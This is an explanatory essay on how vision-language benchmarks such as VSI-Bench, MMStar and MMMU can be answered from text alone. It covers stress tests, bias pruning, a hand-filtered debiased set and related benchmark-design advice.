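In an ordinary blind test of VSI-Bench, *Thinking in Space* ran six strong models without the video, and they generally scored below a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for the task. GPT-4o averaged 14.5%, compared with 34.0% for the baseline. The paper takes these results as evidence that the video is essential. But Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, scores about 43% on held-out questions after training on the rest of the test set.

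| Benchmark | Kind of question | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | indoor videos, mostly templates | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | pictures, templates | +13.1 |
| MMStar (control) | pictures, selected to require the image | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | videos on many subjects | +4.1 |
| MMMU | college-level subjects | −0.7 |

These figures come from the October 2026 revision. The project's web page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, lists much larger gains from the first version, including 31.4 points on VSI-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The CV-Bench gain is the least certain of the new figures, since reruns ranged from about 13 to 18 points. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of a letter, and Brown and colleagues scored those answers at chance. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer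 format.

MMStar's designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image, so the gain on MMStar is surprising. Some of it may be a return to chance, because such a filter can push an untrained model below chance. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) finds that the image doesn't help on only slightly more MMStar questions than random matching would produce. The average accuracy of three models was exactly the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions, compared with 17.0% when the results without the image were shuffled among the questions. On more than half of the tied questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image.

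### Knowledge or patterns?

GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, yet training Qwen2-7B on four-fifths of the questions did not improve its accuracy on the rest. If the wording gave away answers through consistent patterns, the training should have taught the model some of them. GPT-4o more likely relies on subject knowledge. Suppose a question shows a patient's mouth and asks which vitamin deficiency makes gums bleed. A model trained on medical texts can answer without the picture, but training on exam questions about accounting or music would not teach it the answer.

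Two other explanations are possible. GPT-4o may have seen some of the questions during its original training. Models may also use cues that require no training, such as a correct option that sounds more plausible. Brown and colleagues subtract the untrained score, so the gain they report excludes the effect of these cues, and a small gain doesn't show that a benchmark with a high blind score is free of shortcuts. MMMU also covers many subjects, which leaves few examples of any one pattern, and Brown and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound on what a model could learn.

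Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, report the opposite case, a low blind score with a large learnable pattern. They built questions from short clips of actions such as covering or uncovering an object, and removed those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without the video in all three attempts. On the remaining test questions, the model scored 19.3% without the video, where chance is 25.7%. They then fine-tuned it, with the video, on about 57,000 questions filtered the same way. Its score without the video rose to 49.8%.

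Shin and colleagues write that the regularities behind this rise are hard to define, but one follows from how they built the questions. They sorted the actions into 16 families and drew the distractors from the same family as the answer. Eight families have only two actions, so they added two filler actions that are never correct in those families' questions. These families supply 3,433 of the 8,016 test questions. A solver that learns to discard the fillers is right half the time on those questions, which by itself lifts the average from 25.7% to about 36%. A filter based on an untrained model could not catch this. The rest of the rise may come from some actions being more common than others in their family.

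### Two chairs and a two-metre bed

The correct answer is "2" for 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark. One cause is that *Thinking in Space* excludes objects that appear only once, so two is the lowest possible answer. Always answering "2" scores 62% rather than 53% because near misses earn partial credit. If the true count is three, "2" is off by 33%, which is within four of the ten error limits and scores 0.4.

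Object sizes are predictable too. Brown and colleagues ran a second version of their test with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using features such as the typical size of each kind of object in the training parts. It scored 61.4% on object size, about twice the frequency baseline of 29.9%, and relied almost entirely on that typical size. Beds in VSI-Bench average 216 cm with a standard deviation of 17 cm, while ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so typical size is much less useful for ceiling lights. Part of this predictability comes from ordinary knowledge, since models already beat the baseline on object size in the original blind test.

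To test whether models exploit these patterns, *ReVSI* removed every frame that showed the object in the question, so that the correct count was zero. People answered zero every time. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 62.3% of the questions, and Cambrian-S-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on spatial questions, on 1.1%. When the video was black, InternVL3.5-38B answered zero only 1.2% of the time and typically answered "2". This is strong evidence that some models fall back on a habitual answer when there is nothing to count. It is weaker evidence about normal videos, because a model never trained on zero as an answer may still count properly when the object is present.

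### Pruning with a random control

Iterative Bias Pruning uses the bias scores to clean a benchmark. It removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, repeats the stress test on the rest, and continues until the scores are low enough or it reaches its removal limit. The loop comes from AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) study in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. AFLite's classifiers usually receive the full input, while Brown and colleagues' model receives only the text.

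The lamp example shows why the program has to repeat the test. If it removed all 30 questions with a score of 0.75 at once, the lamp would be wrong in all ten that remained, and a solver could always rule it out. If it removes a few at a time, the pattern gradually weakens. After 27 removals, the lamp is correct in three of the remaining 13 questions, which is close to chance, so those three no longer have high scores.

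Removing the questions with the highest bias scores always lowers the average, so a lower average is weak evidence that pruning worked. Brown and colleagues therefore measure the gap between a model's benchmark score with the video and without it, and compare pruning with randomly removing the same share of questions. A useful filter should widen the gap more than random removal does. They use LLaVA-Video-7B, which they fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions about other scenes.

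| Questions removed | Share removed | Gap after filtering | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Highest scores, ranked separately for multiple choice and numbers | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Highest scores, same share of every question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Highest scores, hand-set number for each type | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

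The first version of the automatic pruning didn't change the gap, although the average bias score fell steadily. The questions that were easy to guess must also have been easy for the model with the video, so its scores with and without the video fell together. Judged by the bias scores alone, the pruning would have looked successful. Pruning within each question type widened the gap by about two points more than random removal did.

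The stress test had found nothing to learn on MMMU, so pruning there should do no better than random removal. Pruning widened LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the 4.6 to 8.8 range that 1,000 random removals produced.

Which questions to remove depends heavily on the guesser, and Brown and colleagues write that there is "no single correct pruned set". Only 68 of the language model's 200 highest-ranked questions were also in the random forest's top 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two kinds of guesser used slightly different rankings, which may explain part of their disagreement. Swapping Qwen2-7B for LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the top 1,000.

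### The hand-filtered version

The last row of the table is VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 questions and is the version other researchers use. Brown and colleagues presented it in their original November 2025 abstract as a product of their full framework. In the revision, they call it a pilot and explain that they wrote separate filters for each question type and set the number of removals by hand. The results for VSI-Bench-Debiased therefore do not come from Iterative Bias Pruning.

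On this set, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score drops from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores widens from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random, repeated ten times, left the gap at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Cambrian-S's gap widens from 19.2 to 26.0. The gap hardly changes for models that already scored low without the video.

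Much of the text-only advantage remains after filtering, however. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 25.9 without the video on the original set and 20.2 on the filtered one. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy without the video by 18.8 points on the original set and 11.8 on the filtered set, 63% as much. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the filtered questions, but they recommend doing so before releasing any refined version.

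This makes scores on the filtered set easy to overinterpret. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models fell by only 6.3 points, to 56.4 and 57.0, and concludes that they have real spatial understanding. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also fell by 6.3 points, from 35.9 to 29.6, but its score would not support that conclusion. A blind test on the filtered set would be more informative than the size of the drop.

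### How the filter changed the test

Manual filtering also created a skew. Relative-direction questions ask where an object would be for someone standing by a second object and facing a third. The easy version offers left and right, the medium version adds "back", and the hard version uses four quadrants, such as front-left.

| Difficulty | Options | Original questions | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
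| Easy | 2 | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 3 | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Hard | 4 | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |

The filter was meant to make the benchmark harder to guess, but it raised the share of easy questions in this group from 22% to 55%. If every question counts equally, the chance level rises from 34% to 40%. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions, 60% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones right, both before and after filtering. Its score for relative direction would still rise from 59% to 71%.

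Averaging the three difficulty levels separately avoids the problem but makes the score depend heavily on a small number of medium questions. *ReTAC* (2026) scores the set this way, then gives each of the eight tasks equal weight. The 54 medium questions make up a third of the direction score, and each counts almost four times as much as an easy question. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of nearly seven points on its medium accuracy.

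Separate averages also can't correct for a shift towards unexpected answers within a question type, as in SUREON's filtered questions. Le Bras and colleagues found that human accuracy on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after AFLite filtering. Accuracy probably fell because the filter also removed questions that were easy for legitimate reasons.

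*ReVSI* rewrites the questions instead. It brings back some objects with a count of one, adds questions that count two kinds of object together, and leaves out objects of nearly fixed size, such as beds. The frequency baseline falls from 62.1% to 52.2% on counting and from 47.9% to 31.9% on relative direction. It rises from 32.0% to 40.1% on distances between objects, so even a careful rebuild needs to be checked again on each task. Rebuilding also takes a lot of work, since the researchers re-annotated 381 scenes by hand.

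### Shared scenes and small test sets

VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per scene, so a random split puts questions about the same room in both the training and held-out parts. If a training question gives the order in which a piano, a sofa and a lamp appear, a held-out question about the same objects may be easy. A model trained on videos of other rooms would not have that information. When Brown and colleagues kept all of a scene's questions in the same part, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because of the questions about order of appearance. The language model's gain fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applies to other rooms.

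This method is harder to apply to small benchmarks. Task 2 of OrigamiBench has 173 questions, which would leave about 138 for training and 35 for scoring in each round. Even if we combine the guesser's answers from all five rounds, a score less than six or seven points above chance could be luck. The guesser may also need more than 138 examples to find a subtle pattern. Shin and colleagues found a large effect with 1,000 training questions and a larger effect when they used more.

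Designers of procedural benchmarks can avoid this because a program can make more questions by the same rules. They could train the guesser on several thousand extra questions and use the whole released set for scoring. OrigamiBench's random-fold programs could supply the extra questions, although these may lack cues that occur only in real designs.

### What picture options would need

When the options are pictures, a text-only guesser receives only their letters. It would show no gain on TACIT's pattern puzzles, even though a majority vote over the options gives the answer every time. To detect this shortcut, the guesser would have to be a vision model that receives all the options together. A model that rates each picture separately could learn that the correct sheet tends to be heavily folded, but it could not find the central option, because that depends on the other pictures. Shuffling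 the options during training would keep the guesser from learning to favor certain letters.

Questions from the same folding sequence would have to stay in the same part. In Task 2b, each state is the correct answer to at most one question and can be a distractor in others. If a sequence were divided between parts, a guesser that had seen a picture as the correct answer in training could reject it in the held-out part. This shortcut would come from the split, and a model that had never seen the answers couldn't use it.

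Two rounds of training would cover different shortcuts. In the first, the guesser would see only the options and could learn to pick the most-folded one or the central one. In the second, it would also see the input picture, but not the fold expression, and could learn rules that compare the options with the input, such as choosing the nearest picture. Each round needs an untrained copy of the same model for comparison.

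A random forest could then help identify the cue, using features such as each option's total distance from the others, the area of its outline and the number of visible layers. Brown and colleagues give a useful check for errors, which is to shuffle the answers in the held-out part and confirm that none of its features change. They had to exclude several of their own features because computing them used the answer to the question being scored.

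Once the designers know the cue, they can often replace the distractors and keep the question, which avoids the skew that deleting it would cause. Testing models on a sample of questions with both the original and the new distractors would show whether they had been using the cue.
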